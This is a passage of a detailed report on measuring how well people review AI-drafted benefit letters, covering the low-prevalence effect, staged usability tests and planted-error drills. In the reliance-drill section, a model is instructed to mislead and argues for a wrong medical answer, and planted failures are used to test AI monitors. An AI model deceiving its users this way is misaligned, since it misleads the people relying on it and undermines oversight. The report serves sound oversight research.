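The threshold for flagging a letter that maximises a reviewer's overall accuracy is 1 when half of the letters are faulty, and about 2.7 when 3% are. At 2.7 she would catch only 23% of the errors, so an office that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy rewards them for letting errors through.

### What the false alarm rate can reveal

Caruso and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently attribute the low-prevalence effect mainly to a higher threshold, with little change in ability. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead mainly blame wandering attention. They asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

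Researchers disagree even more about long watches. Klein and Feltmate describe two papers from 1963, one finding that people's threshold rose as the watch went on and the other that their ability fell. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that ability fell in a wide range of tasks. Critics later replied that this could be an illusion, because if people raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, a higher threshold can lower only their catch rate, which looks just like a loss of ability.

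The critics tested this by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included animals without four legs to produce more false alarms. When they compared responses to these words with responses to the real targets, the apparent loss of ability disappeared, but the higher threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such illusions occur but think it goes too far to say that ability never falls.

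For the letters office, the dispute has a practical use. If careful officers catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct letters, a fall in the catch rate to 40% would come with a different false alarm rate depending on its cause:

| Why the catch rate fell to 40% | False alarm rate | Correct letters rejected a month |
|---|---|---|
| Officers want stronger evidence before they object | 0.3% | about 30 |
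| Officers approve half of the letters unread | 2.5% | about 243 |
| Officers have become worse at telling good letters from bad | 5% | 485 |

Real officers may mix these behaviours, so the rates will seldom be this distinct. The test would also need many correct letters, because with only 50 the office would probably see no more than one or two false alarms whether officers had raised their threshold or were leaving letters unread.

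### Why training in skill is not enough

Training officers to recognise errors raises d′ but does not lower their threshold for objecting. If training raises d′ from 2 to 2.5 and the threshold stays at 2, the catch rate rises from 50% to 69%. An untrained officer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 would catch 84%.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also missed rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices.

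The threshold is hard to shift by other means as well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group, which included making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped: short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, in between long stretches of rare ones. It also increased false alarms, which points to a lower threshold. (Planting errors in live work could have a similar effect, because it raises the error rate that reviewers meet.)

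Feedback about misses can also make people readier to object. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers reversed the usual effect and made people object too readily. An office should not mislead its staff like this, but it could tell them about errors they have actually missed.

### How long a check seems worth

Reviewers also have to decide when to stop looking, and psychologists disagree about how much early stopping contributes to the low-prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the early-stopping explanation for moving displays. For documents, Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a simple model of how checking time affects the errors found.

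In the model, a reviewer spends V minutes on a draft. If it contains an error, she needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it, and she is as likely to find it in one moment of looking as in any other. The chance that she has found it by the time she stops is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 39% in two and a half. She finds errors fastest in the first minutes, so halving the time cuts the catch rate by less than half. The office's invented catch rates of 80% and 40% would correspond to about eight minutes and two and a half minutes a letter.

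How long she should spend depends on how often she thinks the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes to put right if it escapes, so finding one saves 590 minutes. If 3% of drafts contain an error, checking at first saves 0.03 × 590/5, or about 3.5 minutes, for every minute spent. The return falls as she continues, because she would probably have found any error by then. She should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute of later work, which happens after:

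V = κ × ln(believed error rate × 590/κ)

If she believes that the AI errs less often than it does, checking looks less worthwhile from the start and she stops sooner. With a true error rate of 3%, the model gives these results for the letters office:

| Error rate she believes | Minutes per letter | Catch rate | Escaped errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 254 |
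| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 300 |

The officer who believes the error rate is 1% will look more productive, because she saves about five and a half minutes per letter. The extra escaped errors create about ten minutes of later work per letter, but somebody else probably does that work. The same problem arises if she knows the true error rate but cares less about the consequences. If she assumes an escaped error creates one hour of work instead of ten, then in the model she approves every letter unread.

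A reviewer's catch rate can fall even when she trusts the AI no more than she should. If the AI improves and only 1.5% of its drafts contain an error, an officer who knows this will check for 2.9 minutes and catch 44% of the errors. The number she misses will still be 85. The better AI saves her time but doesn't reduce the number of faulty letters that reach claimants. This holds until the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

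Lijo treats the reviewer's belief about the AI's error rate as fixed, but in practice a reviewer may form that belief from the errors she finds. An officer who catches 72% of the errors finds one in about 2.2% of drafts. If she takes that as the AI's error rate, she will check less the next month, find fewer errors, and lower her estimate again. In the model, she would stop checking in the eighth month, even though the AI had not improved.

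These figures illustrate how misplaced trust could work and are not forecasts. The model comes from a single independent researcher, Lijo, who works on a company's AI software and prepared the paper with substantial help from an AI system. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but collected no data on people. The model assumes at most one important error in each draft and no false alarms. It also assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error, which is untrue of an officer who does not know the relevant rule. The exact times depend on the shape of the formula. Whatever the shape, the model predicts that a more trusting reviewer will not check for longer or catch more errors, provided that she weighs her time against the harm errors cause.

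### What a realistic test needs

A test should contain errors about as often as the real work does. If half of the test letters are faulty, officers may catch 84% of the errors in the test but only 50% at their desks, even though their ability is the same. A realistic test has to be large, because at a 3% error rate the office needs 1,000 letters to include 30 errors. The office should also not tell officers how many errors there are, and should give them only the feedback they would get in normal work. Otherwise the test may change their threshold for reporting an error, or how long they think a letter is worth checking.

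The test also needs to last as long as a normal session, with the usual breaks, because a reviewer's performance on ten letters at nine in the morning is weak evidence of how they will do on the hundredth letter of the day. The office should calculate the catch rate separately for each part of the session, since an overall average can hide a poor third hour if the first was good.

Finally, officers should work to their real deadlines during the test, with the usual queue and consequences for falling behind. If the job allows two and a half minutes a letter but the test allows eight, by Lijo's formula, officers who catch about 40% of errors in their daily work would catch 80% in the test.

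## How can careless and inexperienced use be tested before a system goes live?

Before an AI system goes live, an office has no past reviews to examine, but it can run a staged test, in which people review prepared material under conditions the organisers set. Makers of medical devices use tests like this to find out whether people can operate a new infusion pump safely, and most of their method can be used to test how people check AI drafts.

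The main US guide to the method is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It replaced a 2016 edition in August. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency aligned its definitions with international standards but kept its core expectations for testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes a similar process in its standard IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020).

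### Predictable carelessness

FDA's 2016 edition defines a *use error* as something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected and has a result the user did not expect. It must also have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and a device fault must not be the only cause. An officer who misses a wrong repayment figure and releases the letter has made a use error. IEC counts use errors as part of normal use and notes that they often point to design flaws.

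Some carelessness is more deliberate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* to its risk standard, *Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The definition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". An officer who has 80 letters left at half past four and approves them unread is misusing the system in a predictable way.

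A third category, *abnormal use*, covers conduct such as sabotage. The Johner Institute's example is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's safety alarms. IEC's process can identify abnormal use but does not assess or reduce its risks. Research Collective, another consultancy, reports that FDA's new definition covers only deliberate acts that the manufacturer cannot reasonably do more to control through design. If the office could still remove the button that approves a whole page of letters at once, approving letters unread is not abnormal use under this definition, and it belongs in the test rather than being left to the disciplinary procedure.

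### Running the test

The office starts by listing the errors that matter. At a public briefing on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials described a risk analysis that lists every task a user performs and marks the critical ones. In the 2016 edition, a task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. FDA prefers to rank use errors by severity because their probability is very hard to know in advance. The letters office might list wrong amounts, misapplied rules, letters addressed to the wrong claimant and missing appeal rights.

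The office decides beforehand what counts as catching each error. If an officer sends a letter back because of its tone without noticing the wrong amount, the office should record a miss, since the amount may still be wrong when the letter returns.

Next, the office recruits people like those who will do the job, including new and temporary staff. FDA advises manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants unless all the users are employees. That exception applies to the letters office, but it can still exclude anyone who helped to choose or design the system. Recruitment may be the hardest step, because ten thousand letters at four minutes each is work for only about five full-time officers. The office will probably have to borrow people from other benefits offices or from its temporary staffing agency.

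Participants should get only the training that real users will get. If temporary staff will receive a one-page guide on their first morning, a test that follows a half-day course won't show how they will perform. People also forget what they learn, so the FDA recommends a gap of an hour to a day or more between training and testing.

The test should include the strains of a normal day as well as the usual deadline and queue. IEC counts stress and shift length among the conditions of use, and FDA mentions distractions and multitasking, so the phone should ring while officers work. The organisers should not ask officers to think aloud, because people work differently when they are explaining each step.

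The office then mixes faulty letters among correct ones, at about the 3% rate officers will see in practice, and counts catches and false alarms. Suppose 15 newcomers each review 100 letters, three of them faulty. If they stop 27 of the 45 faulty letters and wrongly reject 73 of the 1,455 correct ones, their catch rate is 60% and their false alarm rate is 5%. The office should also record *close calls*, such as when an officer approves a faulty letter and calls it back a minute later, because the officer may not notice the mistake next time.

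Finally, someone interviews each officer about every error she missed. FDA recommends neutral, open questions such as "What happened?" Officers can miss the same error for different reasons. An officer who did not know the benefit rule needs training, and one who could not find the file needs a better screen. One who thought the software had already checked the amounts needs to know that it had not.

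Some people know a rule and ignore it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and understand the risk of infection, but say, "that's just not how I do it." Repeating the instruction would probably do little to change their behaviour.

People often do not notice their errors or cannot explain them, but interviews can still reveal that the test itself caused a miss. In another of FDA's examples, a participant does not check a component's expiry date because he does not expect the test to include expired parts. An officer might leave a case file unopened because she assumes it is a dummy. The office can set such a miss aside, but if participants often give this explanation, it should make the test more realistic and run it again.

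A staged test can also make officers look better at checking than they are, because they know somebody is watching and may check more carefully than usual. Only unannounced tests in live work can avoid this.

If the test reveals a serious problem, the office has to fix it and test again. FDA accepts a manufacturer's promise of additional training only if the manufacturer has data showing that the training works. The agency generally prefers design changes, because people forget what they have learned.

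### What a group of fifteen can show

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If the letters office treats experienced, new and temporary officers as separate groups, it needs 45 people.

The figure of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same piece of software and then calculated how many of its known problems smaller samples of them would have found:

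| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

These percentages describe problems with one program and are not catch rates. A group of 15 usually reveals difficulties that many people have. If one officer in five would overlook a warning at the foot of the screen, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. If only one in 50 would overlook it, the chance falls to 26%. The calculation assumes every officer is equally likely to have the problem, which the FDA notes is unrealistic.

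Small groups are much worse for measuring how common a problem is. FDA describes its validation tests as mainly qualitative, meant to find the causes of errors rather than their frequency. This suits a device maker, because a single dangerous mistake is reason enough to examine the design. The letters office already expects some errors to escape and needs to know whether the number is nearer 60 or 180 a month. It can learn why officers miss errors by testing 15 people, but to measure how often they miss them it needs many more faulty letters, and preferably more people.

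### Three tests of people checking an AI agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three staged tests, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and records its steps with screenshots.

In the first test, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 produced a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

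The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's record. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly. People did worst with the flowchart, which drew the most attention to the plan.

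For the third test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary interface. Twelve new participants used both, judging four answers with each. Two of the four answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
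| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The averages the researchers report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence may be the more serious problem. With the ordinary interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases, so that rule would not have helped. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, because a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded success, even if the record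 was wrong.

These differences are uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors for each interface. The rise in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the time saved could be due to chance. Still, if the letters office had tested such a screen and measured only speed and confidence, it would have counted the result as a success.

All of these participants were already familiar with AI agents, and none of the three tests compared people who had more time or training with people who had less. An office worried about rushed newcomers has to vary both time and training in its tests.

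### Testing haste and inexperience together

Suppose the letters office recruits 60 people who have not done the job before. It randomly chooses 30 to take its training course and gives the other 30 only the one-page guide. Within each group, it randomly assigns half to the normal pace of four minutes a letter and half to two minutes a letter. Everyone works the same long shift, so those at the normal pace review 100 letters and the others review 200.

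This is called a 2 × 2 factorial design, because it combines two levels of training with two levels of time. It produces four groups of 15 and shows how much training helps, how much haste harms, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Such a dependence is called an *interaction*. Here are three results the office might get:

| Possible result | Trained, normal time | Trained, halved time | Untrained, normal time | Untrained, halved time |
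|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Training helps only when there is time | 80% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Training protects against haste | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

Readers can compare how far the catch rate falls in each half of a row. In the first row, halving the time lowers the catch rate by 40 percentage points whether or not people have taken the course. The course raises it by 20 points at either pace, so the office can decide about training and time separately.

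In the second row, rushing lowers the result by 40 points for trained people and by only 10 for untrained people. The course adds 30 points at the normal pace and nothing at the faster one, probably because people have no time to use what they learned. The office would waste its money on the course unless it also gave officers enough time. Reporting only the average gain of 15 points would hide this, because the gain is different at both paces.

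The third row would be the best result for an office that expects busy periods, because trained people lose 10 points when rushed, while untrained people lose 30. Perhaps the course taught the trained people to check the amount and the appeal rights first, so they covered the worst errors even in two minutes.

The office may see an interaction with one measure of the fall in catch rate but not with another. If the rate drops from 80% to 40% in one group and from 40% to 20% in the other, it has halved in both, but the first group has lost twice as many percentage points. Percentage points are more useful for the letters office, because each point lost means three more faulty letters reach claimants each month.

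The office should compare the false alarm rates in the same way, in case the course has only made people more suspicious.

Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate includes chance variation from all four groups. At a 3% error rate, each group working at the normal pace would see 45 faulty letters and each faster group would see 90. Even if everyone in a group were equally able, chance could easily move the estimated interaction by about 23 points in either direction, so the 20-point interaction in the third row might not show up. The office would need four times as many faulty letters to halve this uncertainty.

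An organisation can learn more from the same number of people by having each of them work one day with the normal time and one day with half of it, using different letters each day and choosing the order at random. Differences between people then no longer distort the comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a similar arrangement to compare their two interfaces. Training is harder to test this way, because people who have taken the course cannot afterwards be tested as untrained.

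### Looking for the conditions in which review fails

The tests described so far are meant to reproduce normal work, whereas *red-teaming* means deliberately looking for ways a process can fail. The term comes from exercises in which one team plays the enemy, but a review process can also fail without one. Testers for the letters office therefore look for everyday conditions in which officers stop catching errors, and try out those conditions using prepared letters.

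The nearest equivalent in FDA's method is *formative evaluation*, which manufacturers carry out while they can still change the design. It can focus on worst-case conditions, or on rare or especially difficult tasks.

Bulk approval is an obvious place to start. The testers give officers more letters than they can finish, along with a button that approves a whole page of 25 at once. They check who uses it and whether the system then logs 25 separate reviews that never happened.

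A source document may also be out of date. Suppose benefit rates change in April but last year's table is still in the shared folder. Officers who check every figure against it will approve letters with the old amounts and reject correct ones. Careful officers may do worse than careless ones in this case, so telling people to take more care would not help.

Staff can also miss checks when they hand over work. An officer might check the claimant's details but finish her shift before checking the amount. If the screen shows only "in review", a colleague may assume that she has checked both. Testers can stop one group halfway through its letters, have another group finish them, and see which checks nobody makes.

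Two reviewers can also rely on each other to catch errors. If both catch 80% of errors and tend to miss different ones, only 4% get past them both, or 12 letters a month. If each assumes that the other has checked properly and catches only 40%, 36% get past them both, or 108 letters, which is more than the 60 that one careful officer would miss alone. To test this, the office can give the same letters to officers who believe they are the only reviewer and to officers who know that a colleague will also check.

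FDA's hypothetical test results suggest two more conditions to test. In one example, a user is interrupted while entering a patient's data and leaves some fields blank without realising it. In the other, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because it has given so many false alarms. In the letters office, testers might phone officers halfway through a letter, or see what happens when the software puts the same warning on almost every draft.

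Red-teaming finds ways a review can fail, but it does not measure how often the review fails in practice. A review that breaks down in eight of 20 test conditions does not necessarily fail 40% of the time, because testers chose those conditions as likely to cause trouble. To estimate how many extra errors a condition causes officers to miss, the office also needs to know how common that condition is. Suppose that 5% of letters pass through a handover and that officers catch only 20% of the errors in them. Of the 15 faulty letters in that group each month, officers would miss 12. If they worked carefully and caught 80%, they would miss three, so the handover would add nine missed errors a month.

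Red-teaming should come before the representative test, while the design is still easy to change. FDA warns that if a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws in its final test, that test in effect becomes a formative one. An office in that position would have to fix the flaws and recruit new participants to test the version it intends to use.

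## How do organisations plant errors in live work, and is it safe?

Officers in a staged test know they are being watched. An office can find out how they review letters on an ordinary day by putting a known error into live work and seeing whether anyone stops it. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, and some laboratories test their analysts with disguised samples. Organisations have much less experience doing this with AI output. The obvious risk is that a reviewer misses the planted error and it reaches a real claimant or patient.

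### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *reliance drill*, in which an investigator secretly makes an AI system's output worse and watches whether the user follows it. The drill is meant to detect over-reliance, which the paper defines as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone.

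Under that definition, a missed error does not show over-reliance if the officer would have made the same mistake without the AI. The office can avoid most of this confusion by planting only errors that every officer knows how to find, such as a repayment figure that differs from the case file. If the office only wants to know how many errors officers miss, why they miss each one matters less.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps. First, the investigator chooses a mistake, which should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. If any error is unacceptable in the work being tested, the mistake can be small. If speed also matters, the investigator has to decide how wrong a quick AI answer must be before a slower human answer would be better. If nobody knows that threshold, the investigator can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones people miss.

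An AI system can produce the mistakes itself. Hunter and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini a hidden instruction to mislead, and it argued for the wrong answer to an exam question about a heart sound, a question it normally got right. The letters office would do better to edit drafts by hand, because an AI told to mislead might add a second error that nobody has recorded.

The next step is a risk assessment. The most realistic drills are run unannounced during normal work, while the safest are run in a separate test environment that can't affect the outside world. A drill can be more realistic if the investigator is more confident of stopping it before it does serious harm. Hunter and colleagues advise less confidence where people work under time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where there are few other safeguards. They rule out live drills in nuclear command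 and control, because misleading an operator there is always too dangerous. In their example of military staff who watch for attacks, they confine drills to a training environment.

The third step is the drill. In a hypothetical example close to the letters office, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In about one email in a thousand, the AI adds a small but important medical error. The email system prevents doctors from sending anything during the drill, and a doctor who has to answer an urgent message can suspend the drill.

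Afterwards, the investigator looks for harm and puts it right. This includes harm to the staff, who may become anxious about being tricked, grow too suspicious of good advice, or switch to AI tools the organisation does not monitor. The last step is to correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning, then a training course if the problem continues. If many people miss the same errors, the organisation may need to change the process or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

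Hunter and colleagues offer no trial data for these proposals, but they outline an experiment in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted mistakes, followed by feedback. Comparing the groups would show whether a brief drill reduces over-reliance on AI and whether it also makes students reject good advice.

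No organisation appears to have reported the results of a live reliance drill since, including AI companies with good reason to run one. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how far AI developers delegate their research to AI agents, found no comparable test of the people who deal with what the monitors flag. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the monitors nor the staff identify. For major decisions that a company reserves for people, it suggests submitting flawed proposals and counting how many the decision-makers reject.

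*Human review*, part of the AI toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a related test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among its "options to consider". The toolkit lists the ICO's expectations separately, so organisations do not have to do this.

The ICO describes giving reviewers misleading information if they disagree with the AI. The wording is brief, but this seems to test whether people stand by a sound objection. In the letters office, an officer might query a planted wrong amount and receive a false message that the finance team has confirmed it. If she then releases the letter, she has let through an error she had already found. An ordinary drill would not reveal this weakness, because it would end when she raised the query.

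### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have the longest record here of planting errors in live work. Their method is *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as part of a system for measuring the proficiency of staff who screen checked baggage. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, described daily use of the software in TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, and said that it used the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training. Many countries now require airports to use it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

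The method is unusually safe because the planted item exists only on the screen. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the real bag still needs to be checked. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

The largest study here, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. The system aimed to put a fictional threat into 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew it was monitoring them, but they still missed more than one in ten of these threats during the first two and a half years.

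Buser and colleagues compared these results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictional items also found more of the real ones. When a screener's score on the fictional items was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. That is good evidence that planted items can distinguish stronger from weaker screeners. The scores were too flattering as estimates of the catch rate, however, because screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average. (Some of the fictional items look artificial, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible flaws in 24% of them.)

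The system did not produce a usable false alarm rate. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so screeners were right to reject them. Without a false alarm rate, a high score on planted items may just mean that a screener rejects a lot of bags. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) therefore recommend scoring how reviewers handle correct items as well as planted errors. The letters office can do this by having someone recheck the letters that officers send back.

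Buser and colleagues also note that airport screeners who meet threats only through the software may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. After a few months of drills, an officer who finds a wrong amount might similarly assume it is another test and send the letter back without telling anyone that the AI is miscalculating repayments. The office needs a rule that officers treat every error as real until told otherwise.

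### Disguised samples in laboratories

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that US clinical laboratories face sanctions if they do not process planted cases, which are whole samples with results that the testers know and the laboratory does not. Such a sample tests whether staff can get the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about their everyday work if they recognise it as a test.

Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for criminal cases, make up samples with known answers and submit them as ordinary casework so that analysts won't know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised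 only 51 as tests.

The programme shows that an organisation can keep up this kind of secrecy for years, at least when it studies how real cases arrive and copies the details. It also tests every step from the intake desk to the final report, which a fictional weapon on a screen cannot do. The letters office could do the same by inventing a claimant with a complete case file and having the AI draft the letter from an altered version of that file, so that no real person would be waiting for it. The drawback is the work of creating a payment history and previous letters, without which the claimant would soon look odd.

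### Whether planted errors make people more careful

Drills may also improve the review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planted targets helped people to find rare ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. This worked equally well whether the extra displays came in one batch or were scattered through the task, and false alarms stayed rare.

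When people were looking for two letters, planting one of them more often mainly helped them find that letter. Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it.

Both findings limit what the letters office can expect from planting errors. In the scattered version, the extra displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. If the office plants an error in one draft per thousand, its error rate will rise only from 3% to 3.1%, which officers are unlikely to notice. Planting at the airport's rate would mean putting errors in about 290 letters a month, nearly as many as contain real errors. At ten minutes each, preparing them would take about 48 hours a month. And if most of the planted errors were wrong digits, officers might learn to look for little else.

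Simulated phishing offers a more realistic test of whether drills change behaviour. Companies send employees fake scam emails to see who clicks the link, and many give brief training immediately to anyone who does. Hunter and colleagues model reliance drills on this practice.

Large trials of phishing training have had disappointing results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people when they fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with ten fake email campaigns and over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two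 percentage points, and most people spent very little time on the training material.

Officers may respond better than these employees did, because checking letters is their job, while email interrupts most people's work. Going through a missed error with a colleague may also have more effect than reading a web page. But given the results of the phishing trials, the office should run drills to find out how well its review works, without counting on them to make officers more careful.

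### Running drills safely in the letters office

If the office followed the example of one email in a thousand, it would plant ten errors a month among its 10,000 letters, or about two for each of its five full-time officers.

Before the first drill, the head of the office tells all staff that some drafts will contain planted errors, why, and who will see the results, but keeps the timing and choice of letters secret. This answers much of the objection to deceiving staff, because they know the terms of the test. Officers may check more carefully for a while after the announcement, so the office should exclude the first few weeks' results. A staff representative should help write the rules, since officers have reason to distrust a secret test designed entirely by their managers.

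One person, the drill lead, chooses and prepares the letters. She should not manage any of the officers. A technician who runs the dispatch system also needs to know which letters are false, and a deputy must be able to stop the drills if the lead is away. Line managers should not know, because they might warn their teams or watch them more closely that day.

**Preparing a letter.** The drill lead picks a non-urgent draft and checks it thoroughly against the case file, because 3% of drafts already contain a real error. If she planted a second error in one of those, nobody could be sure which one the officer had found. Gan and Gan likewise recommend planting errors only in cases that someone has verified by other means. The drill lead keeps the correct draft, changes one thing in a copy, and records exactly what she changed. Over several months, she varies the type of error and gives each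 officer a similar mix of easy and hard ones.

**Stopping the letter.** When the officer presses "approve", the screen behaves as usual, but the dispatch system moves the letter into a holding folder. The office should not rely on this block alone. If officers miss 30% of 120 planted errors a year, they will approve 36 false letters, and a block that fails once in 100 times would let one out about every three years. A second safeguard, such as replacing the claimant's address with the office's own, would reduce this to less than one a century if it also failed once in 100 times, independently of the first. One software update might remove both safeguards, so the technician should test each separately after every update.

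An error can also cause harm outside the letter. Approval may change a payment or send a copy to another agency, and an officer might read the wrong figure to a claimant over the phone. The drill therefore has to block every automatic action that follows approval, and the false draft should disappear from the case record as soon as the officer decides whether to approve it. The technician should also keep planted letters out of the office's ordinary statistics and any data it uses to improve the AI.

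If an officer finds the error and corrects it, her version should not go out either, in case the system sends the wrong file. The drill lead gives her the original draft to review as normal, just as a screener looks at the bag again without the fictional weapon. At the end of each day, the lead accounts for every planted letter.

If a planted error does reach a claimant, the drill lead phones them that day, corrects the letter and any payment, and stops all drills until the office knows what went wrong. One such escape every few years would be rare compared with the 60 to 180 real errors that get through each month. But the office would have created the error deliberately, and the claimant would have gained nothing from the risk. An office that cannot reliably block its letters should use staged tests instead.

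**When to suspend drills.** Some letters, such as those about an eviction, an emergency payment or an appeal that is about to expire, should never carry a planted error. An officer should be able to suspend drills for the rest of the day at the press of a button, without giving a reason. The lead should stop drills during software faults, when the safeguards may not work.

Deciding whether to run a drill is harder on a busy day. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution under time pressure, but an office that suspends drills whenever the queue grows will never find out what its officers miss when they are rushed. A long queue alone is not a reason to stop, because the planted letters are not urgent and cannot leave the building. If the office is so overwhelmed that even one extra letter would delay someone's payment, the drill lead should wait and recreate those conditions in a staged test.

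**Debriefing.** The drill lead speaks to each officer on the day of the drill, including those who found the error. She shows them the planted error and asks what happened, as the interviewer does after a staged test. She then tells them that most drafts are sound, because an officer who has just missed an error may start to doubt every draft.

The office can measure whether that is happening. If drills raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 7% and the catch rate from 70% to 75%, officers would stop 15 more errors a month and wrongly reject another 194 correct letters, about 13 for each extra error stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. If the false alarm rate rises and the catch rate stays the same, the drills have only added work.

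Anxiety is harder to measure, and Hunter and colleagues recommend monitoring staff morale and mental health. The office could survey staff anonymously before the drills begin and again after three months, then compare the answers. Officers will probably worry less about two planted letters a month than about what managers might do with the drill results.

### What 40 planted letters can show

After four months, the office has planted 40 errors. Suppose officers caught 28 of them, or 70%. With so few errors, luck affects the result, so the office should report a range as well. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If the office repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

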